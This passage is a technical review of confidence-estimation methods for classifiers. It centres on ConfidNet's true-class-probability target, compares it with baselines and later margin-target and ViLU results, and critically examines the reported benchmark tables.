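Corbière and colleagues suggest that TCP works better than the correctness target in practice because it gives the network finer-grained information about the quality of each prediction, which regularizes training (discourages overfitting). They think this matters most when the training set contains very few errors. In the longer paper, they compare the effect to knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher" instead of from plain labels.

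The comparison with knowledge distillation is only partly apt. According to one explanation described in the survey *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a teacher's soft labels help because they are less noisy than hard labels. If 70% of a certain kind of blurred digit are sevens, a student trained on hard labels gets "seven" for some and "one" for the others, and has to estimate the proportion. A good teacher supplies the 0.7 directly, which is the average of the hard labels without their random variation.

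TCP has neither of these features. Its average differs from the correctness target's, so the two ideal regressors differ. TCP also still depends on each example's label. For the blurred digit, the TCP targets are 0.8 and 0.2, while the correctness targets are 1 and 0. The TCP values are closer together, but which one an example gets is just as random.

With two classes, one can work out exactly what changes. If p is MSP and C is the correctness target, then

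TCP = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × C

Among inputs with the same MSP, TCP is therefore the correctness target compressed into a smaller range, and it contains no extra information. The compression reduces the noise and the difference between reliable and unreliable inputs by the same factor.

The effect of using TCP appears only when one compares inputs with different MSPs. Any estimate of TCP can be converted into an estimate r of the chance of being right, by using r in place of C in the formula. The squared error then becomes

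(2p − 1)² × (r − C)²

This is the squared error for the correctness target, multiplied by a weight that depends on MSP.

| MSP | TCP if right | TCP if wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

An error in judging a prediction made with 0.99 confidence counts 24 times as much as an equally large error for one made with 0.60 confidence. Training on TCP therefore gives more weight to confident predictions, including the confident errors that MSP is worst at finding. This could help when data or network capacity is limited, though the advantage would come more from the weighting than from finer-grained information.

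With three or more classes, TCP contains some information that the correctness target lacks. Suppose the classifier makes two errors, both with an MSP of 0.60, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.35 in one case and 0.02 in the other. The correctness target is 0 for both, but TCP is higher for the first, which is a near miss. Near misses often look much like correct predictions, and a network trained to output 0 for them might memorize those images instead of learning a general pattern. A target of 0.35 is easier to fit, so it is plausible that TCP regularizes training here.

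A simpler benefit comes from the correct predictions, which usually make up most of the training set. If a classifier makes no errors on its training images, the correctness target is 1 for every image, and a network trained on it learns nothing about which predictions are risky. But TCP equals MSP for every correct prediction, so a network trained on TCP learns to reproduce MSP, which already ranks predictions fairly well. If the classifier makes a few errors on the training set, the network can start from this ranking and learn to lower some of the scores.

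This fits the claim that TCP helps most when errors are scarce, but it also means that much of the finer-grained information is just MSP, which the classifier already computes. TCP could therefore beat the correctness target by a wide margin without beating MSP. A useful control would give a second network MSP as its starting score and train it to correct that score using the correctness target. If this closed most of the gap with TCP, the advantage would come from the starting point, not the graded targets for errors. Either way, a network needs enough errors in its training data to learn where MSP is too high.

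## The confidence network and its first tests on small image datasets

Corbière and colleagues presented ConfidNet at NeurIPS in December 2019. They tested it on four small image datasets that were standard at the time, and on the CamVid dataset of road scenes. The 2019 results come from single runs. The longer version of the paper reports five runs of the main comparison, and Corbière's 2022 thesis adds some controls, so the averages in those two works are more reliable.

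### Training ConfidNet step by step

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder, which is most of the network, turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layers turn the features into class probabilities. ConfidNet starts as a small extra branch, or head, that takes the same features and outputs a single confidence score. The head therefore doesn't have to learn from scratch what a digit or a dog looks like. Corbière and colleagues train it as follows, with the settings that Corbière gives in the thesis:

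1. Set aside 10% of the training images as a validation set. Train the classifier on the rest with cross-entropy, keep the version with the best validation accuracy, and freeze its weights.
2. Run the frozen classifier on the labelled training images and compute TCP for each one.
3. Attach a head of five dense layers to the classifier's penultimate layer. Each unit in a dense layer takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. The final unit applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
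4. Train only the head, for 100 passes through the images at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The loss is the average of (c − TCP)², where c is the head's output. Keep the version with the best AUPR-Error on the validation set.
5. Copy the encoder, connect the head to the copy, and train both together on the same loss for a few more passes. Lower the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ and switch off dropout, the random disabling of units during training.
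6. For a new image, take the prediction from the original classifier and the confidence score from the copied encoder and its head.

Suppose the classifier gives a training image probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the second class is correct. The target is then 0.25. If the head outputs 0.60, the image contributes 0.35², or about 0.12, to the loss. If the first class had been correct, the target would have been 0.70 and the contribution 0.01.

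Step 5 uses a copy of the encoder because fine-tuning the original would change the classifier's predictions, and so change the errors that ConfidNet has to detect. The low learning rate and turning off dropout keep the copy close to the original. Corbière and colleagues report that fine-tuning with dropout brought no improvement.

The size of the head seems to matter little. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, Corbière varied the number of layers, keeping 400 units in each hidden layer. Three layers were enough to beat MSP, and a deeper head did about as well.

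If training stops after step 4, ConfidNet adds very little computation, because it reuses features the classifier has already computed. Step 5 roughly doubles the computation, since each image then passes through two encoders. The second encoder also takes up memory, which is why Corbière and colleagues skipped step 5 in their later work on domain adaptation for segmentation.

### The comparison with MSP, Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score

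The five-run comparison covers five classifiers. Two classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. One has a single hidden layer of 100 units, and the other is a small convolutional network. A third classifier, also a small convolutional network, is for SVHN. The last two use VGG-16, a much larger design from 2014, one for CIFAR-10 and the other for CIFAR-100.

The other baselines besides MSP are Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score. Monte Carlo dropout here averages the classifier's probabilities over 100 runs and scores each prediction by the entropy of the average. Trust Score uses the training examples to divide an image's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class, so a high value means that the image lies much closer to examples of the predicted class. Both require a lot of computation on large problems, Monte Carlo dropout because it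 runs the classifier repeatedly and Trust Score because it searches for neighbors.

Corbière and colleagues report these averages for AUPR-Error:

| Dataset and classifier | MSP | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25% | 40.98% | 52.13% | 59.72% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.08% | 42.12% | 33.47% | 45.45% |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 46.20% | 45.15% | 44.77% | 48.64% |
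| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37% | 48.08% | 41.80% | 53.72% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30% | 71.88% | 66.77% | 73.55% |

ConfidNet has the best AUPR-Error in every row. MSP, Trust Score and ConfidNet all score the same classifier's predictions on the same test images, so their results differ only because they rank those predictions differently. The comparison is narrow, though, because the images are tiny, the networks were already dated in 2019, and the test images come from the same source as the training images. A NeurIPS reviewer of Corbière and colleagues' paper suggested training on one domain and testing on another, for example on MNIST and then SVHN, but these comparisons include no such test.

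The other metrics show smaller gains. The AURC values in this table are multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset and classifier | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | FPR at 95% TPR, MSP | FPR at 95% TPR, ConfidNet | AURC, MSP | AURC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 97.28% | 97.89% | 14.88% | 11.61% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98.49% | 98.72% | 5.53% | 5.32% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
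| SVHN | 92.93% | 93.15% | 32.17% | 29.90% | 5.58 | 5.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.18% | 92.05% | 49.19% | 45.08% | 12.66 | 11.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.85% | 87.17% | 66.55% | 62.70% | 113.23 | 108.46 |

AUROC rises by less than one point everywhere except on CIFAR-100, where it rises by 1.3. On MNIST with one hidden layer, AUROC rises by only 0.6 points, while AUPR-Error rises by 12.5. When errors are rare, AUPR-Error depends heavily on a small number of correct predictions with low scores. This classifier makes about 195 errors on 10,000 test images. If 195 correct predictions scored below every error, AUROC would still be 98%, because they are only 2% of the correct predictions. But AUPR-Error would be about 31%, because anyone flagging the lowest scores first would have to go through all 195 before reaching an error.

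At the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions on CIFAR-10, ConfidNet misses 45 of every 100 errors, about four fewer than MSP does. The risk-coverage curves show the clearest improvement when the system accepts most of its inputs, between 80% and 95% of them on CIFAR-10 and between 86% and 96% on SVHN. Many real systems would probably operate in these ranges.

The SVHN gain is small by every metric. AUROC improves by 0.22 points, while the reported variation between runs is 0.13 for MSP and 0.15 for ConfidNet. Corbière also shows some SVHN errors that ConfidNet misses, most of them blurred or oddly shaped digits. In one, the classifier labels a 3 as a 9 with an MSP of 0.93, and ConfidNet gives it 0.74. That score should be judged by whether it is low compared with the scores ConfidNet gives to correct predictions, but Corbière counts it as a partial success because it is well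 below the MSP.

Trust Score is second best on the simplest classifier and worst on the two CIFAR datasets. Corbière and colleagues suggest that distances between examples become less meaningful in higher dimensions, which fits this pattern.

ConfidNet's largest gain was on MNIST with one hidden layer, where its AUPR-Error in the single runs of 2019 was 57.37%, nearly 20 points above the 37.70% for MSP. MSP averages 47.25% over five runs, so more than a third of that gain came from an unusually poor baseline. The classifier has only about 80,000 weights, and a five-layer head with 400 units per hidden layer would add about 520,000 more. Anyone able to run a network of that size could use a better classifier instead. The small convolutional network makes about 90 errors on the same test images, less than half as many as the classifier with one hidden layer.

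### Where Monte Carlo dropout does better

In the five-run results, ConfidNet comes first in 22 of the 25 comparisons (five metrics for each of the five classifiers), although Corbière and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it beats the baselines in every setting. Monte Carlo dropout comes first in the other three, including the FPR at 95% TPR of the small convolutional network on MNIST, where the difference is well within the variation between runs.

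The other two are on CIFAR-100 and are more interesting. There Monte Carlo dropout has an AURC of 101.4, against 108.5 for ConfidNet and 113.2 for MSP. To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier's accuracy, Corbière and colleagues also report the excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking would have at the same error rate:

| CIFAR-100 | AURC | AURC of a perfect ranking | Excess AURC |
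|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 113.2 | 61.3 | 51.9 |
| ConfidNet | 108.5 | 61.3 | 47.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 101.4 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

The middle column is the difference between the other two. It is lower for Monte Carlo dropout because averaging 100 runs changes some predictions and makes the classifier more accurate. For an error rate r, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Solving for r gives an error rate of about 33% for the plain classifier and 31% for the averaged predictions. About 6.3 points of Monte Carlo dropout's 7-point lead over ConfidNet in AURC therefore come from fewer errors, and only 0.7 from a better ranking.

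The full 7 points matter to someone choosing a system for use, if 100 runs per image are practical. But the scores are close to tied in how well they find errors.

The dropout baseline could probably have been stronger, because it uses entropy as its score. A reviewer of the paper by Corbière and colleagues pointed to earlier work by Malinin and Gales, in which entropy-based measures did worse than MSP at finding misclassified inputs. Using the highest averaged probability as the score would have shown how much of ConfidNet's lead on the other datasets depends on the choice of entropy.

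### How much the second encoder adds

Corbière reports the AUPR-Error of the head alone (after step 4) and of the full confidence network (after step 5). Comparing these figures with the MSP averages shows where the gain comes from.

| Dataset and classifier | MSP | Head alone | With fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25% | 58.42% | 59.72% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.08% | 44.54% | 45.45% |
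| SVHN | 46.20% | 48.49% | 48.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.37% | 50.18% | 53.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.30% | 71.30% | 73.55% |

On the digit datasets, the head alone accounts for roughly 90% or more of the gain, so the second encoder is hardly worth adding. On CIFAR-10, the head accounts for about a third. On CIFAR-100, it does not improve on MSP, and Monte Carlo dropout, at 71.88%, does slightly better than the head. Corbière writes that the head already improves significantly on the baselines, which is true of the dig​it datasets but not of CIFAR-100.

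An exact tie to two decimals is a little suspicious, and might be a coincidence or a copying error. In the single 2019 run on CIFAR-100, MSP scored 71.99%, the head scored 72.68%, and fine-tuning raised that to 73.68%, so even there more than half of the gain came from the second encoder.

A possible reason is that the classifier's last features contain little information about its errors beyond what MSP already reflects, so any gain must come from details that only the second encoder picks up. If so, ConfidNet without the second encoder would help least on harder image problems, where errors are most common. But step 5 also gives the head extra training without dropout, which might help by itself. Giving the head the same extra training on a frozen encoder would show whether it does, but Corbière doesn't report such a test.

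### Comparison with a second classifier

The full version of ConfidNet needs about as much computation as two classifiers, so a natural alternative is to train a second classifier and average the probabilities of the two. Corbière compared ConfidNet with such a pair in the thesis, using the highest averaged probability as the pair's score.

| Dataset and classifier | AUPR-Error: one classifier | two classifiers | ConfidNet | AUROC: one classifier | two classifiers | ConfidNet |
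|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.30% | 43.70% | 60.17% | 97.22% | 97.25% | 97.90% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 37.87% | 43.16% | 47.81% | 98.54% | 98.70% | 98.75% |
| SVHN | 46.17% | 46.35% | 48.67% | 92.92% | 92.98% | 93.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.88% | 48.81% | 54.00% | 91.45% | 92.26% | 92.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.39% | 70.52% | 73.30% | 85.76% | 86.38% | 87.00% |

ConfidNet has the best score in every row on both metrics, and Corbière concludes that the extra capacity doesn't explain its advantage. But the AUPR-Error columns are weak evidence for this. Two averaged classifiers usually make fewer errors than one, and AUPR-Error tends to fall when errors become rarer, even if the ranking is just as good. On CIFAR-100, that may be why the pair has a higher AUROC than the single classifier but a lower AUPR-Error.

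ConfidNet's lead is narrower in AUROC, which doesn't have this problem. On CIFAR-10, the second classifier gets 0.81 of ConfidNet's 0.94-point gain over MSP, and on CIFAR-100 it gets half of ConfidNet's gain. ConfidNet's advantage over the pair is clearest on MNIST with one hidden layer. The comparison leaves out accuracy and AURC, which would show whether the pair's better predictions make up for its slightly worse ranking. The Monte Carlo dropout result on CIFAR-100 suggests they could.

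The two ideas can also be combined, since a confidence network could learn the TCP of the averaged probabilities. Corbière lists learning the confidence of an ensemble as future work.

### Training images or held-out images

ConfidNet is normally trained on the same images as the classifier. All three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Corbière and colleagues questioned this choice. A classifier makes few errors on its training images, and TCP differs from MSP only on errors. One reviewer noted that many networks are trained until they make no errors on the training set. The obvious remedy is to train ConfidNet on images the classifier wasn't trained on.

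In 2019 Corbière and colleagues also trained the confidence network on the 10% of images they had set aside, instead of on the training images. On MNIST with one hidden layer, AUPR-Error fell from 57.34% to 33.41%, below the 37.70% for MSP. On CIFAR-100 it rose slightly, from 73.68% to 73.85%.

The number of errors available for training explains most of this. The table lists an estimate of that number, based on the classifiers' reported accuracies and the dataset sizes, and the AUPR-Error from the same single runs.

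| Dataset and classifier | Errors in training images | Errors in held-out images | MSP | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | about 910 | about 120 | 37.70% | 57.34% | 33.41% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | about 570 | about 60 | 35.05% | 43.94% | 34.22% |
| SVHN | about 3,260 | about 250 | 48.18% | 50.72% | 47.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 590 | about 10 | 45.36% | 49.94% | 48.93% |
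| CIFAR-100 | about 2,000 | about 1,650 | 71.99% | 73.68% | 73.85% |

On the digit datasets, the classifier is almost as accurate on new images as on its training images. A held-out set one-ninth the size of the training set therefore contains far fewer errors, and the ConfidNet trained on it does worse than MSP. The CIFAR-100 classifier is right on 96% of its training images but only 67% of the held-out ones, so the held-out set contains nearly as many errors as the training set. The held-out errors are presumably also more like the ones the classifier will make on test images.

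The held-out set has fewer correct predictions as well as fewer errors, which could explain part of the drop. Training ConfidNet on a random ninth of the training images would separate the effect of a smaller set from the effect of using new images.

The validation accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 is oddly high at 99.80%, above the training accuracy (98.69%) and far above the test accuracy (92.19%). A held-out set should give a figure close to the test accuracy, so either the number is a misprint or the classifier had trained on the validation images. If the number is right, ConfidNet learned from about ten errors and still beat MSP by 3.6 points. Nearly all of what it learned would then have come from correct predictions, for which the target equals MSP.

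The training-image scores in the table also come from different versions of the network. The SVHN and CIFAR scores match those with a fine-tuned encoder, while the two MNIST scores match those of the head alone. The paper doesn't specify which version produced the held-out scores. If it was the head alone, the CIFAR-10 result would reverse, because the head alone scored 46.44% with the training images, less than the 48.93% reported with the held-out ones.

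Training on familiar images probably also inflates ConfidNet's scores on new ones, and a side experiment by Corbière on calibration error is consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, the error was 22.4 points for MSP, 15.6 for ConfidNet and 5.2 for MSP after temperature scaling. Some error is expected because ConfidNet isn't meant to output the probability of being right, but 15.6 points is a lot. On MNIST and SVHN, where MSP was already well calibrated, ConfidNet was less well calibrated than MSP.

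Corbière and colleagues conclude that held-out images are worth trying when the classifier's test accuracy is low or moderate. A larger held-out set would contain more errors, but it would leave fewer images for training the classifier, which would then make more mistakes. The researchers say the method is limited by the number of errors available for training, and they propose creating more artificially, for instance by heavily distorting the training images. A reviewer of their paper suggested changing the loss so that errors count for more than correct predictions, which would need no extra images.

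## Experiments that change the training target

ConfidNet learns TCP with a squared-error loss, but the same network could learn another target or use another loss. Corbière and colleagues tried four alternatives:

- Cross-entropy with the correctness target. The loss is −log c for a correct prediction and −log(1 − c) for an error, where c is the network's score.
- The focal loss, a version of this cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already scores well.
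- A ranking loss, which has no target value and penalizes a batch of training images when errors score above correct predictions.
- The ratio target (TCP divided by MSP), still with squared error.

The AUPR-Error figures come from the 2019 paper and, for SVHN and the focal and ranking losses, from the longer version.

| Target and loss | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CamVid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no training | 48.18% | 45.36% | 48.53% |
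| TCP, squared error | 50.72% | 49.94% | 50.51% |
| Ratio target, squared error | not reported | 48.78% | 51.35% |
| Correctness target, cross-entropy | 50.00% | 47.95% | 48.96% |
| Correctness target, focal loss | 49.96% | 47.76% | not reported |
| Ranking loss | 48.11% | 44.04% | not reported |

The ranking loss did worse than MSP on both datasets (only slightly on SVHN), even though the metrics measure ranking. This may be because a batch without errors provides no training signal for this loss. The CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies only about 1.3% of its training images, so about a quarter of all batches of 100 images would contain no errors.

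TCP beats the correctness target by only 0.7 points on SVHN, 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CamVid, in single runs without error bars. In the five-run comparison by Corbière and colleagues, ConfidNet's AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 is 3.8 points higher than in the single run, which is more than most of the differences in the table. MSP also rises by 3.0 points, so most of the shift probably comes from differences between the classifiers, which should affect all the targets alike. Judging by the variation between the five runs (0.55 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.08 on SVHN), the CIFAR-10 lead may well be real, but the SVHN lead could easily be chance.

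The experiment also changes the loss along with the target. It trains on TCP with squared error and on the correctness target with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. For an error that the network scores at 0.99, the loss is 4.6 under cross-entropy and 0.98 under squared error. The longer paper mentions training on the correctness target with squared error, which would separate the two effects, but gives no numerical result.

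With that caveat, the results with the ratio target suggest where TCP's advantage comes from. The ratio and correctness targets are both 1 for every correct prediction, but the ratio also varies among errors. This variation seems to add 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CamVid. TCP also varies among correct predictions, where it equals the MSP, and this adds 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 but subtracts 0.8 on CamVid. Corbière and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of errors, which is small on CIFAR-10 but larger on CamVid, where every pixel is a training example. That fits the idea that a target containing MSP helps most when errors are scarce.

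### A target with a guaranteed gap

In August 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed a target meant to fix the weakness of the ratio, which can be almost 1 for an error. Their target, called the margin target here, is still 1 for every correct prediction. For an error it is

TCP / (MSP + TCP + α)

where α is a constant of at least 0 that the user chooses. They prove that no error can reach 1/(2(1 + α)):

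1. In an error, MSP is greater than TCP. The denominator is therefore greater than 2 × TCP + α, and the target is less than TCP / (2 × TCP + α).
2. This upper limit grows with TCP, and TCP is below 1/2 in every error.
3. Putting 1/2 in place of TCP gives (1/2)/(1 + α), which is 1/(2(1 + α)).

For any number of classes, the margin target for an error is therefore below 0.5 when α is 0 and below about 0.455 when α is 0.1. In the earlier example, the classifier gives 0.49 to the correct class and 0.50 to the predicted one, so the ratio is 0.98. The margin target is 0.49/0.99 = 0.495 when α is 0 and 0.49/1.09 = 0.450 when α is 0.1.

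When α is 0, the margin target for an error with ratio r is r/(1 + r), which keeps the errors in the same order as the ratio target but puts them in the lower half of the scale. As α grows, the targets for all errors move towards 0, and the margin target approaches the correctness target. With α at 5, for instance, no error has a target above 0.083.

The guaranteed gap doesn't fully justify the margin target, because the correctness target has a wider gap, from 0 to 1. The separation also holds only when the label is known, as with oracle TCP. If the margin target is better, it must be because a network learns it more easily.

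### Raga identification with balanced batches

Singh and colleagues tested the margin target on a classifier that identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. They used 30-second chunks of concert recordings covering the 12 most common ragas in PIM, a 191-hour collection. The classifier makes about one error for every 8.1 correct predictions. The confidence network is a two-layer head on the classifier's frozen features, without a second encoder.

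Because errors are rare, the head also trains on batches with extra errors. An ordinary batch of 64 chunks would contain about 7 errors, but these always contain 20. The program draws them from a shuffled list of all the errors and reshuffles the list each time it runs out. By the time the head has trained on every correct prediction once, it has trained on each error between three and four times. The loss also gives more weight to ragas with few errors.

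The table compares this scheme with plain squared-error regression. The margin target uses an α of 1/12, one divided by the number of classes.

| Target | AUPR-Error, plain | AUPR-Error, balanced | AUROC, plain | AUROC, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 25.35% | 83.13% | 85.11% | 97.37% |
| Ratio target | 32.64% | 76.01% | 81.74% | 92.74% |
| Margin target | 74.30% | 95.96% | 91.26% | 99.46% |

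For comparison, MSP has an AUPR-Error of 50.59% and an AUROC of 83.60%.

Switching from plain TCP to the margin target and balancing the batches together raise AUPR-Error by 70.6 points. The target's share of that gain depends on the order of the two changes. Balancing the batches first adds 57.8 points, and changing the target then adds 12.8. Changing the target first adds 48.9 points, and balancing the batches then adds 21.7. For anyone who already balances the batches, the relevant gain is 12.8 points. This is still far larger than any gap in the 2019 experiments, though AUROC rises by only 2.1 points in the same comparison.

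In theory, the balancing shouldn't matter so much. If errors appear m times as often as they naturally would, the ideal output of a head that learns the correctness target changes from r to r/(r + m(1 − r)) for inputs the classifier gets right with probability r. With m at 3.7, roughly the value here, 0.9 becomes 0.71 and 0.8 becomes 0.52. The scores fall but stay in the same order. Gains of 20 to 60 points must therefore come from how a real network trains on limited data, or from the raga weights, which can change the order.

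Other results from the same study make it hard to tell which part of the scheme matters. Adding duplicate errors to the training set is nearly the same as drawing errors more often, yet it gave an AUPR-Error of only 29.91% with the margin target, far below the 74.30% of plain regression. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the repeated errors, but their batches repeat errors too. When they reduced the number of errors in each batch from 20 to 10, not far from the natural 7, AUPR-Error was still 91.09%. The raga weights may therefore account for much of the improvement, but Singh and colleagues did not test them alone. Label distribution smoothing, a standard method that gives rare target values more weight in the loss, reached 85.70%.

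### The correctness target and the choice of α

On the raga data, a head trained on the correctness target with cross-entropy got an AUPR-Error of 25.92%, and one trained with focal loss got 24.28%. Singh and colleagues conclude that their graded target is more informative than right-or-wrong labels.

Their results for different values of α point to another explanation:

| α | AUPR-Error | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
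|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.10% | 97.42% | 11.02% |
| 1/24 | 91.15% | 97.29% | 3.48% |
| 1/12 | 95.96% | 99.46% | 1.60% |
| 1/6 | 90.20% | 96.90% | 6.31% |
| 0.5 | 87.49% | 96.77% | 8.10% |
| 1 | 89.33% | 98.02% | 13.09% |
| 5 | 90.40% | 96.71% | 8.38% |

With α at 5, the margin target equals the correctness target for correct predictions and is within 0.083 of it for errors. This small difference can hardly explain the gap between 90.40% and 25.92%, which more likely comes from the loss or the training scheme. Singh and colleagues don't state whether the cross-entropy heads had balanced batches. Until someone trains a head on the correctness target with squared error and the same batches, the 25.92% is weak evidence against that target.

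The α results also show no clear trend. Singh and colleagues write that every positive α beats 0, but α = 0.5 has a lower AUPR-Error than 0, and only 1/12 beats 0 on all three metrics. Moving from 0 to 1/12 lowers the maximum target for misclassified examples only from 0.50 to 0.46. It would be odd for such a small change to add eight points of AUPR-Error when much larger changes add two or less. Random variation between runs could produce this pattern, and the study has no repeated runs or error bars.

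The best row in the table is also the study's main result. That result also uses 20 errors per batch, the mix that gave the best AUROC, though 15 gave a higher AUPR-Error (97.41%). Singh and colleagues therefore appear to have chosen the settings on the same data they used for the final comparison, which would make the 95.96% somewhat too high.

### Is the raga comparison sound?

The comparison with MSP has a further problem, because the rates for the trained heads and for the scores that need no second network probably come from different test data or different calculations. For MSP and the four other scores that need no second network, the reported false-positive rates are 42.25%, 41.00%, 43.00%, 37.50% and 40.75%. All are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a group of 400, since a false-positive rate is a count divided by the size of the group. The rates for the trained heads, such as 46.02%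 and 12.24%, are not multiples of 0.25%.

If the heads' test data contained fewer errors, their AUPR-Error would be lower for that reason alone. The gap between 25.35% and 50.59% may therefore overstate how poorly plain TCP performs. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the error rate, is slightly higher than MSP's.

TCP with balanced batches raises AUROC by nearly 14 points over MSP here, while ConfidNet never raised it by more than 1.3 points in the five-run tests on small images. Chunks of the same recording may be in both the training and the test data, which could explain the larger gain. A recording has one raga label, so a classifier that gets one chunk wrong will often get its neighbours wrong too. A head that has seen some of those chunks could learn to recognise the recording.

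In *Explainable Deep Learning Analysis for Raga Identification in Indian Art Music*, Singh and Arora (2024) divided the data by song before cutting it into chunks. The raga classifier follows their method, which keeps its training and test recordings separate. Singh and colleagues don't describe how they divided the data for the confidence head. The head's training data had one classifier error for every 8.1 correct predictions, about what one would expect on recordings new to the classifier, so the head may have trained on part of the music held out from the classifier. If they split that part by chunk, the same recordings would be in both the head's training and test sets.

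### Two tasks with plenty of errors

Singh and colleagues also applied their method, with the same settings, to a classifier that labels each short frame of a vocal recording with one of seven types of ornament. This classifier is much weaker, making one error for every 2.2 correct predictions.

| Score | AUPR-Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.34% | 77.14% |
| Ratio target | 71.21% | 89.22% |
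| TCP | 76.62% | 92.31% |
| Correctness target, cross-entropy | 81.58% | 92.90% |
| Correctness target, focal loss | 81.41% | 92.96% |
| Margin target | 86.01% | 95.80% |

The correctness target beats TCP by 5 points in AUPR-Error, the opposite of the 2019 result, but by only 0.6 points in AUROC. This comparison of targets is also fairer than the raga one, because the natural mix of 2.2 to 1 matches the mix in the balanced batches, so it matters little which heads were trained on balanced batches. Only the class weights and the loss could still differ between the heads.

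The ornament result fits the idea that TCP loses its advantage when there are many errors. CamVid fits less well, because TCP beat the correctness target there despite many wrongly labelled pixels. The ratio target's results are also inconsistent, since it beat TCP on CamVid but lost to it on the ornament data.

One of the ornament results looks too high. Singh and colleagues report that rejecting about 20% of the frames raises macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) from 0.69 to about 0.95. About 31% of the predictions are wrong, so even if every rejected frame were an error, about 14% of the remaining predictions would still be wrong. A macro-F1 of 0.95 is then possible only if nearly all the remaining errors are confusions between a few common ornaments.

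Stronger evidence for the correctness target comes from *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025), a system that predicts the failures of vision-language models such as CLIP. Nicolas Thome worked on both ViLU and ConfidNet. CLIP turns images and text into vectors. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's vector with the vector for each class name and applies a softmax to the similarities. It needs no training on those classes, and its average accuracy on the study's 13 classification datasets was 62.7%.

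ViLU trains on the correctness target with cross-entropy. It multiplies the loss on errors by log(1 + n), where n is the number of correct predictions per error in the batch. Lafon and colleagues compared this with squared-error regression on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, using the same network and inputs:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR at 95% TPR | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR at 95% TPR |
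|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 95.1% | 30.4% | 84.8% | 64.4% |
| Squared error, weighted | 95.6% | 29.6% | 85.7% | 63.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 97.7% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 48.4% |
| Cross-entropy, weighted | 98.3% | 8.2% | 89.5% | 47.4% |

Cross-entropy clearly does better than squared error, and the weighting improves both slightly. The setting favours the correctness target because errors are common and CLIP hasn't been fitted to the training images, so its errors on them should resemble its errors on new ones. It is less clear what the squared-error version regresses. Lafon and colleagues describe ConfidNet as predicting the classifier's loss, but it actually predicts TCP. If their version regresses the loss itself, TCP might have done better, because TCP differs little from one bad error to another.

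The ViLU paper also compares its method with a ConfidNet-style baseline, which uses squared error and receives only the image's vector. ViLU also receives the vector for the predicted class name and a weighted mix of the vectors for all the candidate classes. Averaged over the 13 datasets, ViLU's FPR at 95% TPR is 27.5 points lower than the baseline's. On ImageNet, the AUROC is 89.5% for ViLU, 80.8% for CLIP's own top probability and 78.7% for the baseline.

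Most of that difference comes from the inputs. When Lafon and colleagues restricted ViLU to the image's vector, its AUROC on ImageNet fell to 78.7%, the same as the baseline's. Adding the vector for the predicted class brought it back up to 88.8%. A confidence network evidently needs information about the prediction it is scoring. The original ConfidNet has more of this information than the baseline, because it reads the features from which the classifier's last layer computes its prediction. ViLU's lead over the baseline is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with the original ConfidNet.

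### A difference of true-class probabilities in cascades

In a cascade, a small classifier can pass an input on to a larger one. The best rule for when to do this depends on both models, because passing an input on doesn't help if the larger model will also get it wrong. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the system should pass an input on when the larger model's chance of being right exceeds the smaller model's by more than some threshold.

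They trained a small network on held-out data to estimate this difference from the first model's probabilities, so that the system can decide without running the second model. One target is the difference in correctness, which is 1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the smaller one is, and 0 otherwise. Another is the larger model's TCP minus the smaller model's.

The two targets again have different losses. Jitkrittum and colleagues used squared error for the difference in correctness and absolute error for the difference in TCP. The best constant under absolute error is the median, which can be far from the mean. Suppose that for one kind of input, the larger model raises TCP by 0.9 on 40% of inputs and by 0.05 on the other 60%. The mean gain is 0.39 but the median is 0.05, so a network trained with absolute error would tend to leave all these inputs to the smaller model.

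The results are curves of accuracy against the share of inputs passed on. The correctness version showed the clearest gains under distribution shift, where the training data had many examples of some CIFAR-100 classes and few of others but the test data were balanced. But in one test, where the second model specialised in dogs, the correctness version overfit badly despite having hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units.

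### Moving a trained head to new data

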